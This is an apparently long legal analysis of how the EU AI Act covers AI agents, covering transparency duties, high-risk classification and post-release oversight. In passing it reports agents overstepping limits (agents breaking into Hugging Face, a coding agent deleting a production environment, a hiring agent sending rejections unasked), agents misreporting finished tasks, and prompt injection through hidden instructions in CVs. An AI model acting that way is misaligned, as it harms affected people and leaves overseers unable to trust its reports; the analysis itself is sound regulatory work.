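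### Is a payment an output?

The last two elements are that the system generates outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" and that these outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments".

Suppose the office's agent pays an invoice. The language model generates a short structured text that names the payment tool, the payee and the amount. Ordinary software reads the text and sends a request to the bank, which moves the money. A lawyer could call the text the output and the transfer its effect, or treat the whole payment as the output.

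The definition covers the agent on either view. Payments are not on the list of outputs, but "such as" suggests that the list only gives examples, and a payment fits one of them, "decisions", anyway. According to the European Commission, a recommendation becomes a decision when software applies it automatically, and a decision produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention. The Commission also counts data flows and software ecosystems as virtual environments, so deleting a file influences one. If a person must approve each payment, the agent is making recommendations, which are also on the list.

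Whether an agent's action counts as an output matters more for rules that depend on where the output is used. The Act applies to a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU. Suppose an American company's agent, not sold in Europe, deletes a customer's files from a server in Lyon. If the deletion is an output, there is a fair argument that the Act applies. The argument is weaker if the only output is an instruction the agent generated in Ohio. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not be enough to bring providers of interactive and generative systems under the transparency duties.

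Those guidelines leave open what counts as an output. The Commission includes actions among a system's outputs when it explains what it means for the system to interact with someone. It says that a web request or browser action is not synthetic content when it explains which outputs must be marked as AI-generated. The two statements are compatible if "output" is a broader term than "synthetic content", but they mean that the same tool call can count for the duty on interaction and not for the duty to mark content.

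### How firm is the Commission's answer?

The European Commission gives a different reason for its published view that the existing definitions cover agents. It says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is an AI system because the agent will usually have some form of interface. The Commission adds that it cannot be more precise than "typically".

The conclusion that agents are covered is sounder than the reasoning behind it. Some agents run in the background without a screen, and Article 3(1) does not mention an interface. The Commission's earlier account of decisions and their effects supports coverage better.

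Some readings are narrower, but they differ little in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues say that "most" agents are AI systems. One likely exception is the stock-ordering program that the American drafters had in mind in 1999, if people wrote all its rules. *Mind The Gap* complains that the Act groups agents under catch-all definitions, so it concedes that the Act covers them but questions how well it fits them.

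It is harder to tell how many AI systems a company has. Bristows points out that an agent that delegates work to specialist agents may be one system or several, depending partly on whether companies sell the specialists separately. The number of systems determines how many assessments the providers have to carry out.

### Duties written for conversation and content

Three of Article 50's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, are relevant to most agents. Providers must tell people who interact directly with their systems that they are dealing with AI, and must mark synthetic content. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

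Bristows thinks these duties were designed for chatbots and generative tools, whereas agents can affect many people who never chose to interact with AI. The Commission has tried to address this through its guidelines, which do not bind courts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) that the final version includes wording specifically about agents.

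The European Commission's guidelines on transparency obligations came late. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, said that they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

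### Emailing a stranger

Suppose the office's agent finds a plumber online and emails her to ask for a quote. The European Commission applies the disclosure duty when an AI system is intended to interact directly with a natural person, as this agent is. The duty applies even though the agent wrote first, the plumber might reply only once, and she works for a company.

The software firm that provides the agent must therefore design it to disclose that it is AI, for instance with a label at the top of the email. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" is enough. If the firm cannot predict whom the agent will contact, it must design the agent to disclose that it is AI whenever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The email needs no label if an employee properly reviews it and sends it herself, but it still needs one if someone merely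 could have stepped in.

The Commission also wants the agent to disclose whom it is acting for, which is useful to a plumber who needs to know who will pay her. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A court could decide that the Commission has added a duty the legislature did not write, much as the Fifth Circuit decided about the FCC when it rejected the agency's written-consent requirement for marketing calls.

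The Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange in which people can give the system input. If the hiring agent sends two hundred rejections from an address that accepts no replies, its provider could argue that the agent does not meet the interaction requirement. The Commission would probably disagree, since its example of a labelled email does not depend on a reply. If the provider's argument succeeded, the rejections would need only a machine-readable mark, which applicants would not see without a detection tool. From December 2027, employers will have a separate duty to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

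### Filling in a web form

Now suppose the agent orders paper through a supplier's website by entering a product code, a quantity and an address. Nobody at the supplier reads the form. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page says the disclosure duty does not apply to systems that work only in the background or through machine-to-machine communication. The marking duty does not apply either, because the agent has produced no synthetic content for a person to read, and the size of the order affects neither duty.

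The result changes if the agent submits a three-paragraph complaint about a damaged delivery through the supplier's online form and a clerk reads it. The provider must mark that text, and if the agent goes on to handle the clerk's replies, it must disclose that it is AI. The law therefore imposes more requirements when the agent complains about a delivery than when it spends thousands of euros by mistake.

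This is difficult to build, because an agent usually cannot tell whether a person will read a form, and the form may have nowhere to put a label. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and authority. This would work only if websites checked the proof, as with the certificates that Hacker and Holweg propose for contracts. A voluntary code of practice helps companies meet the marking and labelling duties but does not cover disclosure, so providers of agents must choose their own methods.

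### Two agents negotiating

If the supplier has an agent too, the two agents might negotiate the price of the paper. The European Commission excludes such exchanges from the disclosure duty if their outputs are not intended to reach a person, and from the marking duty if no person perceives the outputs. These exclusions follow from the purpose of Article 50, which is to protect people from deception, impersonation and manipulation.

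In practice the exclusions are hard to rely on. It may be unclear whether an agent is bargaining with software or with a human sales assistant, so a cautious provider will have it identify itself at the start of every negotiation. Agents can also negotiate in ordinary language, and a manager may read the messages after a bad deal. Because the provider has to decide whether to mark each message when the agent writes it, before anyone knows who will read it, marking every message is safer.

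The Commission expects an agent to tell its own user that it is AI at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, including when it has relied on another AI system's output. This informs the office manager that she is dealing with AI, which she already knows. Article 50 does not require the agent to ask her before it accepts a price, and contract law determines whether she has to pay.

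### Publishing text

The duties fit best when an agent publishes something. Suppose a company has an agent run a local news page, and the agent posts a summary of a town council's decision. The provider must mark the text. The company must also label it visibly, because it informs the public about a matter of public interest. The company has this duty even if the agent chose to post the summary. In the European Commission's view, a deployer is responsible if it decides what to use a system for and how, even without technical control over it.

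The company does not need a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must consider the substance and at least check the facts. Review by a second AI system does not count, nor does correcting only the grammar. If the agent makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A page that an agent rewrites every hour therefore needs either a permanent label or an editor who checks each substantive change.

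The labelling duty has limits that apply whether or not an agent is involved. It does not cover novels or most advertising. A private individual whose agent posts about politics as a hobby is also exempt, although the provider must still mark the text. If the agent replies to readers' comments, the disclosure duty applies as well.

Like the American rule on artificial voices, these duties depend on what reaches a person. They therefore adapt fairly easily to an agent that writes to people, but they cover little of what an agent does when no person receives its output.

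### Covered, but with little to comply with

Even if an agent meets the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, the Act may not impose a significant duty on anyone. The European Commission expects "the vast majority" of AI systems to face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's shared drive deletes the wrong folder. The agent is an AI system that made a decision and changed a virtual environment, but it contacted nobody and published nothing, so Article 50 does not apply to the deletion. Unless the agent is high-risk, the Act does not require its provider to test it for such mistakes, or to make it keep logs or ask before deleting. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, but those bans do not cover accidents like this.

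Nannini and colleagues list the laws that common types of agent trigger. A customer service agent triggers Article 50 of the AI Act because it talks to people. An accounting agent that checks invoices and starts payments triggers data protection law, but they list no AI Act duty for it unless it assesses creditworthiness. The accounting agent may therefore face fewer duties under the Act than the customer service agent, even though it moves money.

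This may be reasonable. A company can limit which files its agent may delete, and its contract with the provider can settle who pays for a loss. Strict duties for every agent that moves a file would burden many harmless tools. But this argument holds only if the Act identifies the dangerous agents in some other way. For most of them, the Act relies on its high-risk class, which depends largely on what the provider says the agent is for.

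## Can an agent that does many jobs be classified by its intended purpose?

The EU AI Act took the idea of "intended purpose" from product safety law, which uses it to decide which rules a product must meet before it goes on sale. For example, a thermometer is a medical device if it is meant for taking a child's temperature, but not if it is meant for roasting meat. Regulators cannot foresee everything a buyer might do with a product, so they apply the rules for the use the manufacturer advertises.

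Article 3(12) of the Act applies the same idea to AI. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

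The EU's former Medical Devices Directive defined intended purpose in much the same way, by the label, the instructions and the promotional material. In December 2017 the Court of Justice applied that law to software in *Snitem* (C-329/16). A French trade association and Philips France had challenged a national rule that required certification of software that helps doctors prescribe. The Court held that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions or excessive doses is a medical device, even though it never acts on the patient's body, but that a program that only stores and transmits records is not. If a product contained both kinds of module, only the medical ones needed the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

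That approach works when programmers have built the functions separately. An agent based on a language model uses the same model and tools to book a meeting and to compare two job applicants, so it has no separate recruitment module for an inspector to examine.

### How purpose decides high-risk status

Under Article 6, most office agents could be high-risk only through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

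- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, including access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, so working in one of them does not by itself make a system high-risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives an example from the Commission's draft guidelines on policing. A system that predicts whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but one that predicts whether crime will occur in a particular place is not.

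In the European Commission's draft view, the list of uses in Annex III is closed, so a system can be high-risk under that annex only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The provider must determine this before release. Human involvement does not change the classification, because the system's purpose is the same even if a person makes the final choice. By the same logic, an agent's autonomy does not make it high-risk, although the Commission must consider autonomy when it decides whether to add a use to the list.

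Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that do have a listed use, provided they pose no significant risk of harm. A system must meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by making a text clearer without changing its conclusion.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
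4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, as a search tool might.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can disagree and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

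The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly, and its recruitment examples show roughly where it would draw the line.

| What the software does | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges applications by email | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checks whether an applicant is a member of the bar | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
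| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Decides for itself which qualifications the job needs | High-risk | Affects who can succeed |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Influences who gets an interview |
| Gives applicants a risk rating after a background check | High-risk | Profiling |
| Helps a candidate tailor a CV | Outside the listed use | The candidate controls it |

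The Commission's examples mostly describe separate programs, but an agent may do several of these tasks in one run. The Commission would treat linked AI systems, expressly including agents, as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A software firm therefore could not divide its hiring agent into a sorter, a scheduler and a ranker and claim that only the ranker is high-risk. The scheduler would keep its exemption only if it were genuinely separable and did not feed into the ranking.

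This is a sensible rule against evasion, but the draft states it two ways. Under one paragraph, an agent's linked actions count together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph appears to deny the exceptions to any system within an agentic system. Read literally, that would make an interview scheduler high-risk merely because an agent runs it. The later paragraph is probably a loose summary of the earlier one, and the Commission should correct it.

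### An assistant for any office task

These rules are fairly easy to apply to an agent with one job, but harder to apply to a general office assistant that reads email, searches the web, edits spreadsheets and fills in forms. Its developers may never have thought about recruitment, but it can rank job applicants and mark a college's exams, and both are listed uses.

Article 3(12) could support two readings when applied to such an assistant. The narrow reading limits its purpose to the uses specified in the documents, which excludes hiring if the manual never mentions it. Hardly any general assistant would then be high-risk, and a provider could avoid that classification by saying as little as possible. Under the broad reading, a provider that offers an assistant for any office task intends all such tasks, including hiring. Medical device law leans towards the narrow reading. A recital of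 the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation states that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it.

Nannini and colleagues contrast an agent that ranks applicants with one that summarises meetings, and assume that someone can say which of the two jobs a given agent does. The office assistant does both. The objection by Gardhouse and colleagues about drawing a system's boundaries at deployment is strong here, because the boundary between a general assistant's uses decides whether the heaviest duties apply.

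### What the Commission proposed in May 2026

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. In paragraph 12, the Commission adopts a version of the broad reading. It will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's documents offer the system for almost any kind of task without consistently restricting it or ruling out those uses. The system will then count as high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities.

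Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not exclude them from an agent's intended purpose if the provider's examples or general presentation promote them. For example, a provider could not rely on terms that forbid screening job applicants if its home page shows a manager using the agent to screen them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material.

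The Commission also says that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. This can be reconciled with paragraph 12, where foreseeability helps bring a use within that purpose, by considering the provider's description first. An employer that uses the assistant for hiring is misusing it if the provider has clearly ruled out hiring, however predictable that use was, but not if the provider has offered the assistant for everything.

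However, the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to plan for foreseeable misuse as part of risk management. A firm that avoids the high-risk class by excluding hiring has no such duty to prepare for employers that ignore the exclusion.

A provider could also challenge paragraph 12, because the guidelines will not bind the courts. Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified" in the provider's information and does not mention deemed purposes. The Commission has a good answer when a firm advertises an assistant for any office task, because that description includes hiring. Its case is weaker when a firm lists functions, such as reading email and editing spreadsheets, without saying what customers should use them for.

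The Commission does not appear to have published the final guidelines by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future advice.

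### Three ways to sell the same agent

The draft's effect is clearest if the software firm sells the same software under three descriptions, and an employer buys each version to handle its two hundred applications.

In the first version, the firm promises to find "your five best candidates", which makes the agent high-risk. It remains high-risk even if the firm adds that a manager always makes the final decision. The exceptions do not apply because the ranking influences who gets an interview. The agent is probably also profiling the applicants, since it evaluates their suitability from their personal data. The firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

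The firm markets the second version as "an assistant for everything your office does". The advertisements show it booking travel and chasing unpaid invoices. One clause in the terms of service prohibits using it for "regulated purposes". Under paragraph 12 this agent is probably high-risk as well, because the firm presents it as suitable for everything and the only limit is vague and hard to find. From December 2027 the firm would have all the duties of a high-risk provider, even if most of its customers never use the assistant for hiring. The employer would still be only a deployer, because hiring falls within the deemed purpose.

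The firm sells the third version as an email and calendar assistant. The manual describes sorting messages, drafting replies and arranging meetings. Every document states that customers must not use the agent to assess job applicants or for the other high-risk uses it lists. The advertisements are consistent with this. On the Commission's reading, the agent is not high-risk.

The software can rank applicants equally well in all three versions. Product law has always treated similar objects differently according to what their makers sell them for. But a meat thermometer is awkward to use on a child, while the email assistant can easily be used to rank CVs. The firm could program the assistant to stop and call a person when it recognises a job application, which would protect applicants better than the warnings. However, paragraph 12 concerns how the firm describes the product, so the firm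 can apparently avoid the high-risk class without adding this block.

### When the employer changes the purpose

An employer that buys the email assistant may decide to rank applicants with it anyway. Article 25(1)(c) covers this. According to the European Commission's summary, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. The rule expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

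The employer would then have to write technical documentation and demonstrate compliance for software it did not build. Under the 2024 text of Article 25(2), the original provider stopped being the provider of that particular system, but had to help the employer comply by cooperating closely, supplying the necessary information and giving reasonable technical access. The original provider was exempt from these duties if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

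Where that exception applies, the firm's careful exclusion keeps it out of the high-risk class and also relieves it of the duty to help an employer that ignores the warning. The employer then has the provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out. A well-advised employer would buy a proper recruitment tool instead, which may be what the legislature wanted, but a small employer without a lawyer probably won't realise that it has become a provider.

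It is also unclear how much use amounts to a change of purpose. An employee might once paste ten CVs into the assistant and ask which look best. If that changes the purpose, the employer should have carried out an assessment beforehand. If it is only misuse, nobody has any high-risk duties, even though software that no one tested for that task has compared ten people. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this question.

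The hardest case is one in which nobody chooses to use the assistant for hiring. The office manager tells it to clear the inbox, a task the manual describes. The agent finds the applications, decides that ranking them is the efficient thing to do, and sends the rejections. It is hard to argue that the employer modified the purpose, since the manager followed the manual. The software firm excluded hiring in every document. The definition of foreseeable misuse also fits badly, because it refers to human behaviour and interaction with other systems but not to steps a system chooses for itself.

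This is the best example in support of *Mind The Gap*'s criticism of static intended purpose. A regulator could still argue that the employer changed the purpose by leaving an agent alone with an inbox full of applications, or that "clearing the inbox" is such a broad description that paragraph 12 applies. Both arguments are plausible, but a regulator is likely to make them only after the applicants have received their letters. Systems are classified before release so that someone tests them first.

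### Would every general assistant become high-risk?

Some lawyers think the Commission has gone too far in the other direction. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) warns that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption, which may be difficult to rebut, that broadly marketed tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are high-risk. It notes that many providers openly advertise general tools for human resources, recruitment and public-sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini also expects the Commission to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

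DLA Piper argues that the user of a general tool defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to what the provider intends. The user does know the actual use, however, and Article 25(1)(c) can lead to the same result when the provider has excluded that use. But if the provider has advertised its assistant to recruiters, there is little reason to put the provider's duties on an employer that believed the advertisement.

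A provider can keep a general assistant from being classified as high-risk by consistently excluding the listed uses, and many probably will, so the fear that every such assistant will become high-risk is exaggerated. A provider that did not exclude them would have to test its assistant against measures suited to its intended purpose, which would then include ranking applicants, assessing borrowers and marking exams. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to draft their promotional material carefully and avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. General assistants will probably stay much as they are but come with longer lists of forbidden uses. Those lists have some value, since an employer that reads a plain warning may choose a tool whose provider has tested it for recruitment.

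Excluding every listed use may be harder than it looks, though. The employment area includes access to self-employment, and the European Commission would apply this to software that helps customers select self-employed people. Its high-risk examples include a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for consumers.

An office might ask its assistant to get quotes from three self-employed plumbers and choose one. The Commission would leave out software that compares offers, unless it in effect selects, excludes or evaluates the person rather than the proposal. An assistant that rejects a plumber because her price is too high is comparing offers, but it may be evaluating a person if it rejects her because online reviewers call her unreliable. Few offices would guess that this could bring in the same rules as hiring an employee, and a provider that wanted to be sure of avoiding those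 rules would have to forbid an ordinary errand.

The Commission could reduce both problems by giving more weight to what an agent can do. A record like the certificates that Hacker and Holweg propose for contracts could show that an agent has no access to recruitment files or must hand applications to a person. A regulator could test that claim by sending the agent applications. The agent might fail to recognise an unusual application, and a determined employer could disguise one, but the test would still give the regulator better evidence about the product than a sales brochure.

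### Harm outside the listed uses

However broadly the Commission reads a provider's sales material, it can only bring in uses that Annex III lists. The list omits some uses that resemble recruitment, such as choosing a tenant for a private landlord. Being refused a flat may matter as much to an applicant as losing a job, but the listed uses for essential services concern public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. An agent that chooses tenants is therefore high-risk if it assesses applicants' creditworthiness, but apparently not if it chooses them by how polite their emails are.

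Other agents can do serious damage without assessing anyone. An agent that invests a pensioner's savings badly is not judging her creditworthiness, and the agent that deletes a company's files is not doing anything on the list. Financial regulation or a contract may protect the pensioner and the company well enough. The rejected tenant has less protection, because she has no contract with the landlord and may never learn that the decision was automated.

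The Act's route for regulated products contains a possible alternative, a test based on what happens when the software fails. Under a paragraph inserted in 2026, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it otherwise serves only convenience or efficiency. A similar test for office agents could be based on how much money an agent can move or how many files it can delete without approval. It would cover the accounting agent, which the present list mostly misses. It would not help the tenant, because an agent can treat her unfairly while working exactly as its provider planned. Providers would also find it harder to apply before release, since the result would depend partly on which accounts and folders each customer connects.

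The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Choosing tenants might fit under essential private services. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is much harder to place. No provider would list breaking into another company's computers as an intended purpose, so a classification based on purpose would not have identified the danger. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, how these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. Those questions concern the companies' own risk assessment and security, regardless of what customers use their models for.

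## Do duties set before release work for an agent that keeps changing?

If the software firm accepts that its hiring agent is high-risk, then from December 2027 it must check the agent against the Act's requirements and document the results before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that for recruitment, as for every Annex III area except biometrics, the firm carries out this conformity assessment without an outside body.

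The EU borrowed this procedure from product safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a design and then sells copies of it. The procedure works less well for an agent with memory and a changing set of tools, because each copy can change after the sale. The drafters expected some change, so they made several duties continue after release and included a special rule for systems that keep learning. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the July 2026 amendment contains no changes to the articles on risk management, logs, human oversight or accuracy, so those articles still read as they do in AGORA's copy of the original law, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

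### Risks and records

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has chosen in advance.

Duties set before release are manageable for a program that only scores CVs, because the firm knows what the program can do. An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody planned. One with twelve tools can make five calls in 248,832 different sequences, so the firm cannot try them all, but it can limit what any sequence could do. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person, and to enforce limits in the software that connects the agent to its tools. The model may not follow an instruction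 not to delete files, but it cannot delete anything through a connection that has no delete function.

Limiting an agent's permissions does less to prevent unfair judgments. An agent that can only read applications and return a list can still rank people unfairly, so the firm also has to test the ranking.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, so the drafters expected them to reveal change. For a fixed program, recording the input, the score and the software version may be enough. To explain why the hiring agent placed an applicant 140th, the firm would also need to know which memories the agent read, which tools it had and what those tools returned.

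Nannini and colleagues want providers to save dated versions of the agent's memory, its list of tools and the rules that govern it, so that they can replay an earlier run. Otherwise a provider cannot tell a lasting change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. Engineers can build this, but the saved memories contain applicants' personal data, so a deletion request may have to apply to every saved version.

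### What should a stop button stop?

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

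A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving. But if an employee stops the hiring agent after it has sent 80 of 200 rejection letters, those 80 people already have them, and the database may list the other 120 as rejected too. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Act treats halting as straightforward, although an agent may take irreversible actions and may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. Stopping the agent after the damage would not have helped much in a case they report from December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

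The firm can deal with much of this by creating a safe state. It could hold the letters in a queue until an employee releases them, so that none have been sent if the agent is stopped before then. Nannini and colleagues recommend such confirmation for irreversible actions when the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. Meanwhile, the agent could continue work that does not depend on the letters, so employers would have less reason to switch the checks off.

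A queue works only if the employee reads it. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. They also cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. An employee who relies on the agent's report may not know when to press stop, so the firm should show the employee figures from an independent source, such as the number of letters the mail server has sent.

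Gardhouse and Oueslati also criticize Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention and neglecting technical tools such as anomaly detection and automated logs. This criticism is less convincing because Article 12 separately requires logs, and Article 14 requires providers to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible.

### Accuracy, robustness and a vending machine

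Article 15 requires a system to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. Since no ranking of applicants is definitively correct, the hiring firm could report narrower measures of accuracy, such as how often the agent misreads a qualification and whether it ranks an application differently when only the name changes.

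Gardhouse and Oueslati find robustness a more promising measure than accuracy, but say the Act concentrates on technical redundancy, such as backups, rather than on objectives that shift gradually or failures that appear only after long use. Article 15 does address one kind of gradual change, though. The provider of a system that keeps learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that saves its own rankings and consults them next time is such a system.

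Their criticism of the security rules is also slightly overstated. They say the attacks listed in the Act do not reflect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. But the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which could cover a CV with hidden instructions. Since the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system can also satisfy Article 15's security requirements by meeting certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

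Consistent performance is harder to establish, as Anthropic's 2025 vending machine experiment, Project Vend, illustrates. In the first phase, which lost money, Claude kept notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once, but it still did not reliably learn from its mistakes. After an employee questioned its discounts, Claude said it would end them, then brought them back within days. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

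For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better oversight tools, and added another AI agent as "CEO". This version did well in Anthropic's offices but badly at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it ordered live fish for the vending machine. An AI supervisor like this might help a provider reduce risk, but it could not replace the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

A provider that had tested the second system only in Anthropic's offices would have got a misleadingly good result. But the trials do not measure how memory changes an agent over time. Anthropic changed the models, tools and supervision together, so the results don't show which change helped. The newspaper's staff may also have pushed the agent harder. The trials are better evidence for setting fixed limits and for testing an agent in several workplaces, with people who try to exploit it. If the checkout software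 had blocked any price below cost, Claude could not have sold metal cubes at a loss, whatever customers persuaded it to do.

### Watching the agent after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for hiring agents.

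The provider may struggle to get the data, because the agent works inside the employer's systems. Applicants it wrongly rejects seldom find out, so complaints will reveal little. The provider could instead test each customer's agent regularly. Suppose that before release it has the agent rank the same 200 invented applications twenty times, and any two of the top-ten lists share at least eight names. Each month the provider copies the customer's agent, including its memory, and repeats the test on the copy to keep the invented applicants out of the real memory. If the June list shares no more than five names with any of the original lists, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the provider should look at what the agent has stored.

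Such a test can find only the differences that the invented applications bring out. Nannini and colleagues also cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but does not progress steadily. A monthly test could therefore miss a sudden change.

### When does a change create a new system?

If the firm finds a change, it must decide whether the change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23), meaning one that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. If so, the law treats the system as new, and the firm must assess it again. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

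In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the test to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial modification. It is less sure when the retailer extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one, which could greatly change the tool's accuracy.

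Much depends on how broadly the provider wrote the initial assessment, since a change it planned and assessed is not a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that they must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider therefore cannot rely on merely stating that its agent improves with use.

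### A new tool and a new habit

Suppose the firm assesses its hiring agent in January 2028. The documents list its tools as email, a calendar and the applicant database, and allow it to remember which job-related skills a recruiter values.

In March the firm adds a tool that searches the web for applicants' professional profiles. The agent's purpose is still to rank applicants, so the change matters only if the tool affects compliance. It probably does, because applicants with no online profile may fall in the ranking and a web page may contain hidden instructions. The firm did not plan for the tool in January, so it has to assess the agent again. If an employer had connected the tool itself, the employer would have become the provider. Neither the firm nor the employer would need a new assessment if the firm had planned for the tool in January and tested the agent with it.

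A recruiter at one company happened to interview several people who lived near the office. The company's hiring agent saved a note that she prefers local applicants and began to rank them higher. She chose her next interviews from the agent's list, so they seemed to confirm the note. By June, hardly anyone from the other side of the city reached the top ten. Where people live can correlate with their ethnicity, so this ranking may be discriminatory.

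Nobody has changed the software, but Article 3(23) doesn't require that a person make the change to an AI system. The firm might rely on the exception for systems that continue to learn. Nannini and colleagues use "continuous learning" for changes such as updates to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and treat memory that gradually shifts an agent's behaviour as emergent drift. Recital 128 describes learning more broadly, as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a saved note too. The exception could therefore cover the agent's memory in general, but not this habit, because the January documents allowed the agent to remember skills but not addresses.

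The habit is probably a substantial modification, since the bias affects compliance. By the time the firm finds out, the employer may have been using what is legally a new, unassessed system for weeks. The firm can delete the note, restore an earlier version of the memory and restrict what the agent may save. Article 15's rule on biased outputs applies whether or not the habit counts as a modification, and it should have led the firm to set that restriction before release.

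Product law treats a modification as a single event, while an agent may change continuously. Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest tension in the current framework. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. That would suit an agent that changes a little every day, although CERRE acknowledges the extra burden on companies.

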